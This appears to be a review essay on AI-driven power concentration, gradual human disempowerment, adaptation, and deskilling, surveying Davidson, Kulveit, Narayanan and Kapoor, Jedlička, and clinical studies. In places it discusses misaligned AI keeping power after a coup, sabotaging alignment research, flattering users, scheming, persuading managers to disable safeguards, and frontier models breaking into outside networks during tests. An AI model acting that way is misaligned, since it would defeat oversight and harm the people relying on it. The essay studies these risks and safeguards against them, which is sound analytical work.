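Davidson and colleagues want AI companies and governments to agree in advance on rules for the use of AI. Companies would train their systems to obey the law and limit their use in contracts with governments. Government AI would not serve any party's interests, and no single person would command enough military AI to take over the country.

Independent auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, which would require access to the training data and the models' inner workings. Other testers would try to get around the safeguards. Companies would also have to protect their models from their own senior executives, who may be able to demand access that nobody else has.

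The authors recommend making AI that is good at strategy widely available, so that no one has the only good adviser. For AI that is good at hacking or designing weapons, they instead want several bodies to share access or oversight, including auditors, different government agencies and legislators from all the main parties. Hadshar made a similar suggestion to Qureshi, that several branches of government should have the best AI systems.

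Governments should also buy military AI from several suppliers. Davidson told AXRP that even two companies would provide much of the benefit. Each could audit the other's systems, and one company's AI could be able to shut down a robot that the other's AI controls. This works only if the companies are really independent. If both used the same AI to design their products, whoever controlled that AI might be able to compromise both.

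A leader who wants more power will presumably try to remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that he could not remove all of them alone, because a contract, for example, has two parties. They also think many people would seize power only if they got an easy chance, and that even powerful people have reason to support safeguards while they don't know who will get that chance. This argument is more convincing for safeguards already in place when the chance arises. Davidson acknowledged on the AXRP podcast that AI companies might be in a weak position if a government demanded systems without any guardrails.

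### Would rivals, courts or the AI itself stop them?

On AXRP, Filan asked Davidson why other people would not use their own AI to stop someone from taking power. Davidson answered that they might have worse AI, or equally good AI but no authority to install it. A judge with an excellent AI adviser, for example, still cannot put it in charge of the army's robots. Rival AI companies therefore offer much better protection if the state uses systems from more than one of them.

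Putting more people in control of powerful AI also carries a risk. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay on superintelligent AI, argues that if most people had it, one of them would eventually use it to cause enormous destruction. Preventing this might require watching everybody, so the essay concludes that concentrating control as far as possible may be the safest course. This is a good argument against giving everyone AI that can design weapons, but a weaker one against letting courts, legislators and auditors inspect such a system, which is closer to what Davidson and colleagues propose.

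Divided government can slow a leader down without stopping him. Davidson says that in Venezuela, opponents briefly jailed the head of state, who got out, won re-election and went on to become an autocrat. Courts and legislatures also need other people to carry out their decisions. A court ruling against a president has little effect unless officials and soldiers follow it, and AI might replace those officials and soldiers. Davidson is much less hopeful about countries that are already autocratic, because their leaders start with most of the power they would need.

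Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might involve two uncertain steps, each with a probability of around 40%, which would give 16% if they were independent. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a president or a company could attempt a coup. The figure is best read as a sign that he considers the risk serious.

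Davidson and colleagues want companies to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do, but they also explain why this might not work. In a constitutional crisis, authorities disagree about what the law is, and a leader could use AI to help him write a convincing legal justification. Human operators currently make the legal judgments when militaries use AI, and commanders may not want a machine that can overrule them. Making AI systems always obey a court or committee would not help either, because that body could then take over the country itself.

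A human army also has the advantage that each soldier decides separately whether to obey an order. Thousands of copies of one AI model would probably all reach the same conclusion, so a single mistake about the law could affect them all. Even if most of the copies refused, that might not be enough to stop a coup. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other forces did not intervene.

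Filan worried about the opposite problem, that AI systems might obey the law too strictly. The United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. The designers of an AI army would have decided in advance, perhaps without meaning to, what it would do if California tried to leave. Davidson agreed that even a careful attempt to make AI follow the law could prevent some worthwhile changes.

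### Would a human power grab make an AI takeover more likely?

Some people who worry about AI taking over might prefer a human dictator. In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, one commenter argued that a dictator could end the race between AI developers, which causes much of the risk of an AI takeover. Another calculated that, on this argument, human takeovers would do more good than harm whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%, assuming a human takeover destroyed 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroyed nearly all of it. Davidson puts that chance at roughly 10%.

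This calculation assumes that human takeovers are as likely to prevent an AI takeover as to spoil a future in which nobody would have taken over. A reply in the discussion disputed this, arguing that anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust it with a great deal of power, which a misaligned AI could easily keep for itself. If the AI hands the power back, alignment was probably going well, and AI would probably not have taken over even without the coup.

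Suppose, for illustration, that AI would take over in 30 of 100 possible futures and nobody would take over in the other 70. Now suppose that a person takes over in 10 of the 100, and that each human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. Together, the 10 human takeovers do as much harm as one AI takeover. If they are spread evenly across all 100 futures, they also prevent 3 AI takeovers, but if they all occur in the 70 good futures, they prevent none.

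A defender of the report added that the possibility of a human takeover could make an AI takeover more likely. Countries and companies would race harder if the winner could dominate everyone else. People who wanted power might also follow an AI's plans without fully understanding them. A misaligned AI could gain influence by helping such people against one another.

A human takeover could also be worse than the calculation assumes. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he describes as rough, that future AI will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He notes that people fall far short of those standards and that current models are kinder, more patient and more honest. But if an AI seized power, its training would have failed in some important way, so the good behaviour of current models may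 be weak evidence of how that AI would behave.

Most of the proposed safeguards would help against both a takeover by people and one by misaligned AI. An audit that checks whether an AI is loyal to an executive might also reveal that it is pursuing its own goals, and good security makes it harder for either a person or an AI to tamper with a model. The main exception is a plan to merge all AI development into one project. The report's defender guessed that this would lower the risk from misaligned AI but raise the risk that a person would take over. Davidson told AXRP that he would prefer several carefully regulated projects.

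## The view that dependence is existential only if the AI is misaligned

People who depend on an AI system can still direct it if it obeys them, so some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that dependence alone could deprive humanity of its future. Several argued this in the online discussion that followed the paper, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, develops the argument at greater length.

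The critics have in mind AI systems that each faithfully serve the person they work for. Researchers call this single-single alignment because it involves one AI and one user. The critics claim that gradual disempowerment would stop being an existential threat if developers achieved this at little extra cost, though they don't claim that anyone has.

### Asking the AI where a policy leads

Suppose a minister is considering a law that would let AI systems own companies. She asks her AI adviser what the country would look like in thirty years, and it tells her that people would have lost control of most of the economy. She doesn't want that, so she drops the law. The critics expect shareholders, board members and heads of government to ask such questions because powerful people usually want to stay powerful.

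People could also keep control through ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people would no longer earn wages, but some would still own companies, land and buildings. If AI systems earned no wages either, all income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give it to people. People with money would also decide which films and AI companions sell, so a culture that harmed its customers might lose them.

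The notes also argue that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because the AI might be more competent and less selfish than the people it would replace.

These arguments are much more reassuring for owners than for everyone else. The notes' author accepts that economic power could become far more concentrated, and objects mainly to the claim that *everyone* would lose power, including the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies. The author guesses that this outcome, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Whether rule by a small elite would itself be an existential catastrophe is a separate question. Even owners might do worse than the argument suggests. One *Gradual Disempowerment* author replied that it is hard to invest in the whole of a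 radically changing economy. Someone with shares in today's companies could miss most of the growth if it happens in new ones.

### Would careful owners fall behind?

A defender of the paper offered a thought experiment about two teams of people and AI. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, but insists that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the defender expects team A to survive, with its people no longer in control.

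A critic answered that team B's AI could copy team A's. It could run the business just as fast and make the same investments, while leaving people the final say over what to do with the proceeds. This is known as strategy-stealing, the idea that if a strategy would win power for an AI with its own goals, an aligned AI could use it on behalf of people. Team B would then lose almost nothing by keeping its people in charge.

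It would lose more if it still had to make its AI trustworthy. The critic imagined two companies, with B's lead over A equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and the leader taking everything. If B stops for *d* months (up to three) to work on safety, and this work succeeds with probability *p*, then

P(B wins and its people keep control) = (3 − d)/6 × p.

If B's AI were already aligned, B would need no delay and its chance would be 1/2. If B stops for one month and has an even chance of success, its chance falls to 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. That is a large loss, but the critic attributes it to unsolved alignment and expects B to suffer it only once.

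The defender of this view expects people to keep accepting losses from delay, which can compound. A company that is 10% smaller than its rival after one delay will stay 10% smaller if the two then grow equally fast. If it instead loses 10% relative to its rival every year, it will be 35% of its rival's size after ten years and 12% after twenty.

I expect the answer depends on how closely people supervise the work. An owner who has to approve every trade permanently slows her company down. If she lets the AI trade freely and only decides how to spend the profits, she avoids that slowdown but is much less likely to notice if the AI stops serving her.

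### What it would cost to support everyone

Critics also argue that people would be cheap to support in a much richer world. Giving $10,000 a year to each of 8 billion people would cost $80 trillion a year, compared with current world output of roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates.

| Size of the world economy | Yearly output | Share needed to pay everyone $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | $120 trillion | 67% |
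| Twice today's | $240 trillion | 33% |
| 10 times today's | $1,200 trillion | 7% |
| 100 times today's | $12,000 trillion | 0.7% |

The critics have the bottom row in mind. But even at 20% growth a year, the economy would take about 25 years to become 100 times as large. People might lose their jobs long before then, when supporting them would still be expensive. The payments would also buy less if AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity.

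More importantly, the calculation shows only that support would be affordable, not that anyone would provide it. People still go hungry even though the world can already afford to feed everyone.

One participant in the discussion compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on labour. The first employs one person and five AI workers, and the second employs ten AI workers. The participant argued that investors will prefer the second, however rich the world is. The critic did not dispute that this is a reason to expect unemployment, but replied that somebody could still pay for people's upkeep out of the profits. People without jobs would then rely on whoever controls those profits.

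### AI that serves companies and states

The paper also replies that most AI systems will serve organisations. A chief executive has to help her company grow to keep her job, and a prime minister faces similar pressure from his party and the state. An AI could therefore serve a company faithfully without serving any particular person well. The critics answer that people ultimately run these organisations, and that no shareholder benefits from ending up dead or powerless.

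Good advice also helps only people who ask for it and follow it. One commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have asked some of the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, but either didn't ask or didn't listen. Officials might ask their AI how to avoid embarrassment instead of what would be best for the country. A law-abiding AI might warn a citizen that people were losing control of his government but refuse to help him do anything drastic about it.

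Some problems can also be solved only if nearly everyone cooperates. If half the countries in an arms race let their AI systems negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse, the race continues. One of the paper's authors compared humanity to monkeys whose forest lies beside a growing city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, but other humans are richer and keep bidding for the land, so eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell. He wasn't certain that this would happen to people, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together.

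Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, defends the paper more forcefully. He separates the problem of making AI do what its users want from the problem of keeping control once AI is better than people at almost everything. On his account, people could lose control even if AI followed every instruction, because they would choose to let it act alone. A company that tells its AI to make as much money as possible, and never interrupts it, would beat one that keeps asking for human approval. Zvi thinks this will happen by default. His argument holds only if keeping people in charge is a large and lasting disadvantage, and he doesn't measure that disadvantage.

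### What each side concedes

The critics accept that most ordinary people could lose their economic value and much of their political influence. One critic named three conditions for people to stay in control: developers can prevent serious lying by their AI, AI systems don't get strong property rights before people can trust their values, and no war breaks out that could destroy humanity. This critic agreed that if any of these failed, the pressures described in the paper would make it hard to recover, and estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them.

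*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also takes seriously one version of the paper's scenario, in which AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. They flatter their users and play down long-term risks, and companies keep selling them because customers like them. People who insist on more truthful AI become a shrinking minority.

One co-author of the paper accepted that solving alignment might be enough. Another said the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does roughly what its developer wants, he thinks people could still lose control. If it means that AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, he agrees that they would not. Part of the dispute is therefore about the definition of "aligned". The stronger definition makes the critics' claim easier to defend, but it is much harder for any developer to meet.

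### Does powerful AI mean powerless people?

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems become very powerful and have no concern for human welfare, and asks whether people would then lose power to them.

He distinguishes power *over* someone, which is roughly the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, from power *to* do things. When someone has illegitimate power over you, you lose by definition. But a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power to do many things, and so do her patients. The usual argument that AI will seek power concerns power to do things, because money and technology are useful for almost any goal. So it doesn't follow directly that people must lose whatever AI gains.

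Bales describes three kinds of loss:

- *Domination* means that AI has illegitimate power over people. He concentrates on cases where it actually uses that power.
- *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives, for instance because they cannot get food or shelter.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

AI might dominate people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that this requires an AI of intermediate ability. A weak system could not overpower people, while a far stronger one might have no use for their work and nothing to fear from them. Even for an AI of intermediate ability, trade could be a better option than force, since people might fight back with other AI systems.

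AI could also harm people without controlling them, by taking the resources they need. This is much more likely if it has goals that can never be satisfied, such as making as much money as possible forever. A system asked for advice on one share purchase in the next minute has little reason to take over anything. Bales considers the case for the more extreme assumptions speculative and concludes that the matter is unsettled.

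Bales's categories also apply to the earlier example in which people's spending grew while their share of the total fell to 13%. Those people might still live well, so they need not be incapacitated, but they would be partly disenfranchised. In Bales's own, larger-scale example, people keep the Earth and AI controls the rest of the galaxy. His paper does not settle whether gradual disempowerment is likely, because he sets aside the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to steer.

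### Why dependence still matters

If misalignment is the real danger, dependence can still make it worse. In simplified form,

P(lasting loss of control) = P(AI is misaligned) × P(nobody corrects it in time, if it is misaligned).

As the critics argue, dependence would not matter if there were no chance that the AI was misaligned. But suppose the chance is 10%. If people would fail to correct a misaligned system 20% of the time, the overall risk is 2%. If dependence raises that failure rate to 90%, the overall risk is 9%, even though the AI is no more likely to be misaligned.

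Dependence can raise that second probability in several ways. In the hospital from the first section, a doctor who can still read scans might notice that the AI has begun to miss tumours. If she can no longer read them, the hospital may learn of the problem only when patients die. Even if she notices, the managers may keep using the system because nobody else can do the work.

The same applies to alignment research. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects people to give much of this research to AI. Systems that are aligned well enough could help align their successors, but others might make little progress or sabotage the work, so somebody has to be able to tell which kind is doing the research. It also suggests leaving much of the problem of gradual disempowerment until later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. That is reasonable only if they can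 still check the help they get.

Live Science reports that frontier models broke into outside networks during tests in 2026, which suggests that capable agents can act outside their authorised scope. The break-ins alone don't show that an agent seeks lasting power or that people could no longer stop it. But a system is much easier to stop when hospitals and power grids don't rely on it.

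## The view that societies will be disrupted but will adapt

Some researchers think hospitals and power grids will come to rely on AI gradually, giving people time to decide how much to depend on it. Others expect people to fight back once AI starts to take away their jobs or their say in decisions. Still others think that depending on AI would usually be worth it, as depending on electricity has been. All of them can accept that there will be serious trouble, but they doubt that people will be powerless to prevent a permanent loss of control.

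### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, but they think it will take decades to transform the economy and that people can stay in control of it without any technical breakthrough.

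Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI system might plan a hospital's budget better than any accountant, but it has no power over the money if it can only write suggestions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to limit the power that AI systems have. Many people who worry about superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) concentrate instead on giving systems the right goals, because they doubt that anyone could keep very capable ones from gaining power.

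Engineers already have many ways to keep AI systems under control. For example, a hospital that lets an AI system order its medicines can give the system access to the stock records but not to the payroll, block any order above a set amount, and make every order easy to cancel. Auditors can test the system once a month. Nobody has to approve each order, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider such approval a poor safeguard. The person approving would either accept every order without checking it or slow the hospital down until a less careful competitor overtook it.

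Like Kulveit and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to push people out of individual decisions, but they think organisations will keep control at a higher level because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. This is encouraging, but it involves only a few companies, and car crashes are easy to see. Customers and regulators might not notice for years if a bank gradually lost the staff who understood its lending.

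Governments can also discourage carelessness through regulation. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and airlines all had periods when they sacrificed safety to compete, until regulation made them bear more of the cost. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large gap on the question of who keeps control. The coups that Davidson and colleagues fear depend partly on AI soldiers, and a general who expects to lose a war has much less reason than a car company to worry about licences and lawsuits.

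### Why adoption could take decades

A better AI model changes a hospital or a bank only after somebody builds a product with it, people learn to use the product, and the organisation rearranges its work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last step to be the slowest. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric power gained little. They needed about 40 years to work out that electricity let them put machines wherever the work required, and they then had to redesign their buildings and change how they hired and trained people.

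Mistakes slow adoption further. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made it less useful for detecting cases that doctors had not yet recognized.

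Figures for how many people use AI can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The resulting gain in labour productivity was estimated at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

These figures are more than two years old, and models have improved greatly since. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) argued that reliability has not kept up. An AI agent that completes 70% of a set of tasks might get the same 70% right every time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any of them. In the first case, a company can give the agent the tasks it always gets right. In the second, the agent would complete a given task correctly five times in a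 row only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan also points to jobs that people expected AI to eliminate. Employment of radiologists has grown, although a famous prediction ten years ago was that they would be nearly extinct within five years. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, even though machine translation was almost as good as theirs nearly a decade ago. This is good evidence that a capable system does not immediately replace people, but weaker evidence that people keep control, since a radiologist may keep her job and still approve whatever the AI suggests.

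### What Narayanan would count as a catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan was a little more cautious in his 2026 keynote. He said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity. One example he gave was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors. He still doubts that this would transform the economy quickly. However clever an AI system is, a new medical treatment may need trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

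In the same talk, Narayanan discussed a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. The critics in the previous section think such a future could be fine if the AI is aligned. Narayanan calls it dystopian either way, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government. He therefore agrees with Kulveit and colleagues on much of what should be avoided. Unlike them, he does not think this future will come by default, but he says preventing it will take policy, politics and hard work.

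He also described a "dependence spiral" in his own research. When he uses AI for a task he has not mastered, he loses what little skill he had and needs the AI more the next time. He tries to learn a task before he lets AI help with it, and spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working. A professor may find time for this more easily than a junior employee with a deadline.

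The view is partly advice, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide. They think people *should* keep AI under control and predict that people mostly will. Companies may not follow even good advice, so the evidence for the prediction has to come from the slow pace of adoption and the consequences of mistakes.

### Resistance

Slow adoption would also give people time to organise. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that accounts of gradual catastrophe, including those by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, include only the feedback that makes things worse. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, expect companies to spend profits from automation on lobbying. Jedlička says these accounts omit feedback that works against the harm. Workers who fear for their jobs might strike, for instance, or vote for a party that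 restricts layoffs.

Jedlička gives the historical examples of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, the American screenwriters' union demanded rules on AI during its 2023 dispute, and some opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt its training data. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals AI now threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers.

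These cases are much stronger evidence that people resist new technology than that their resistance succeeds. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Screenwriters would also have much less bargaining power if AI could write films that audiences liked just as much.

Resistance depends on what people believe about AI as well as on what AI does. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to. Narayanan says that in every case of AI-related software layoffs his team examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. If he is right, companies may be provoking opposition to AI over job losses it did not cause. People also disagree about how to describe the technology. Audrey Watters objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026),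 a talk in a university series on AI in education.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before anyone builds AGI. People frightened by a prediction that AI will take control might then prevent that outcome, making the prediction false.

Countries may also adapt differently. Jedlička suggests that Europe's worker protections could soften the effects of job losses, while China's government could restrict AI through its tight control of the economy. This makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely. But a country that adopts AI slowly still has to trade with faster adopters and defend itself against them, a pressure that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise.

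Adaptation would not necessarily be peaceful. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists", including people whose jobs depend on the AI industry, in conflict with radicals who want to stop it. Some people might defend AI because they are attached to an AI companion. A government could also suppress a revolt and lock in a society's course for decades or permanently. Jedlička warns that societies have escaped technological traps before but are not guaranteed to do so again. His argument makes it less plausible that people would gradually lose power without resistance, but a violent conflict could also leave a few people in command.

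### The case for delegation

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if well-aligned AI makes better decisions than people, refusing to use it leads to avoidable deaths and wasted money. In the hospital from the first section, doctors read 90 scans in 100 correctly and the AI reads 96. If the hospital reads 50,000 scans a year, refusing the AI means 3,000 more mistakes.

Dependence would have to be very costly to outweigh that. Suppose the doctors lose so much skill that they would read only 75 in 100 correctly without the AI, and the AI is unavailable for a fraction *f* of the year. The hospital's average accuracy is then

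96(1 − f) + 75f,

which is better than 90 as long as *f* is less than 2/7. The AI could be out of service for more than 100 days a year, and patients would still receive more correct readings than if the hospital had never adopted it.

The same reasoning applies to science and administration. An AI system that finds a promising drug a year earlier, or decides benefit claims in a day instead of a month, helps people who would otherwise have waited. Institutions that fail to modernise also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not updating it.

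People also depend on many things they could not make themselves. Hardly any surgeons could build a generator or make an antibiotic, but few people think surgeons should practise operating without them in case they disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that people have always been powerful because of their tools, which let a person today do far more than an ancestor with much the same brain. On this view, working with AI makes someone more capable, even if she would be helpless without it.

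This case is convincing for most individual decisions, but less so for all of them together. The calculation assumes that the AI fails only for a while and that each mistake harms only one patient. If thousands of hospitals use the same system, they could all lose it on the same day, and there would be no neighbouring hospital to take their patients. Electricity also differs from AI in that some engineers understand a power station well enough to repair it, and a power station does not recommend which patients to treat first. A society that delegates that kind of decision needs some way to notice when the recommendations get worse.

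### How people reacted in 2026

Much of the reaction to AI in 2026 consisted of proposals. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and outside review of his company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* (2026), written for investors, doubted that the companies were serious and predicted that adoption would keep growing even if they were, because existing models would become cheaper. Slower development would give people more time to prepare for more capable systems, but it might do little to reduce their dependence on existing ones.

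The proposals became more specific in the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter from early December, that Amodei published a second essay setting out five things he wants in AI legislation and the steps Anthropic had taken on its own. OpenAI agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company to check its systems. It also published its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested companies use the measure to track the pace of progress. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* adds that senators called for action. Mowshowitz (2026) listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a single November issue, *AI #195*.

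Governments have been slower to adopt less dramatic measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would rather help hospitals and schools defend their computers than restrict which models companies can release. But they admit that the US government has done little of this. In May 2026 they could find no concrete federal action even on audits and transparency, which both sides of the argument support.

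Kapoor and Narayanan recommended better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, which somebody could use to make a dangerous virus. By late November the United States had a national policy on screening nucleic acids such as DNA, according to Mowshowitz. In December he reported that the government and eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, had urged a rapid move to stronger encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. The adaptation view predicts corrections like these, but they address dangers that officials can easily recognise. A gradual loss of influence is harder to recognise.

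### Would people react in time?

The argument from slow adoption does not apply to every danger. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can use a new AI model without waiting for an organisation to retrain its staff. They expect many poorly defended systems, including hospitals and power grids, to be at risk. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, agrees that AI has affected jobs only slowly but expects it to become dangerous much faster.

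Adoption could also speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand in 2023 but since 2025 have used agents that write and edit whole files. An AI company is unusually willing to use its own product, and code is unusually easy to check, but developers are now trying to increase adoption in other industries too. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026), an opinion article, says that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, and gives the example of the author's bank, which still has no reliable chatbot. It adds that Anthropic has started a joint venture to place its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. Once a few banks have much better chatbots, the others will be under pressure to follow.

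More capable AI might help with this work too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that an AI model might train its own successor within a year or two, at least at a less advanced level, and that he was not sure society was ready. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts destabilising changes within a few years, but argues that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. Even linear progress could be too fast for a legislature that needs several years to pass a law.

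Organisations might also choose to keep less control than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. By the time anyone wants to challenge a decision, there may be nobody left with the expertise or standing to do so. This could happen even in a company that tests its AI carefully, because the tests might show that human reviewers rarely improve the AI's decisions.

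People may not resist a change they do not experience as a loss. *Memetic Capture* (2026) makes this argument about culture, which shapes what people want. If AI gradually changes which stories people enjoy and whom they trust, they may simply feel that their tastes have changed. This is a serious problem for Jedlička's account of resistance, though it applies much less to people who have just lost their jobs.

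Voluntary restraint also depends on competitors. A developer that slows down alone could lose its lead within months, because rivals would probably follow a breakthrough after a month or two, according to Mint's article. Such a short lead also weakens the case for racing. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can build a world in which they keep meaningful agency only if competing powers remain stable enough to allow it.

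### What would count against this view

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep advancing, so the share of work that people do with AI would test their view better than another impressive model would. Suppose that share was 3.5% in August 2024, the top of the range they cite. It would reach 56% in August 2028 if it doubled every year, but not until 2036 if it doubled every three years. The faster growth would be hard to reconcile with their view that the change will take decades, especially if hospitals and courts were letting AI make final decisions, not just draft letters.

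Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that experiments in which AI persuades people to give a little money to charity would not settle the question about persuasion, because people often do that willingly. If AI could regularly persuade managers to switch off safeguards that protect the managers themselves, limiting its power would be far harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

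The claim that carelessness is bad for business would be hard to defend if companies with weak controls kept winning customers after serious accidents and regulators did nothing.

Jedlička's view is harder to test because he thinks unrest could erupt suddenly after a long quiet period, so a few calm years would be weak evidence against it. Much stronger evidence would be large, organised movements that won elections or held long strikes and still failed to change how companies and governments used AI.

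## Does relying on AI weaken people's own abilities?

Narayanan's "dependence spiral" is only one professor's experience, but researchers have tested the same idea on doctors, programmers, students and online volunteers. They looked at whether people do a familiar job worse once the AI is gone, whether beginners fail to learn the job, and whether people accept an AI's wrong answers. These problems can occur separately, since a skilled doctor may accept a bad diagnosis on a busy afternoon without having lost any skill.

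### Doctors after three months with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect adenomas. The centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared those unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the centres introduced AI.

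Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they had started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Something else may explain it, though, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have had the same effect. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed up appointments, and the centres went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor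 spent looking.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% before they had any AI. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or there were fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall in detection.

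Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance. His team cites two smaller experiments that make this plausible. In one, people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI help. In the other, doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. Both suggest that doctors pay less attention, which is probably easier to reverse than losing the ability to recognize an adenoma.

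### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about cause because the researchers assigned people to use AI at random. In the first experiment, online volunteers solved 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone, and they also skipped more.

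In that experiment, the researchers excluded people who could not solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but someone with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. They fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

The second experiment also showed how much depends on what people ask for:

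| How people used the AI | Problems solved after it was gone | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| For direct answers | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all, though they had it | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI (comparison group) | 77% | 7% |

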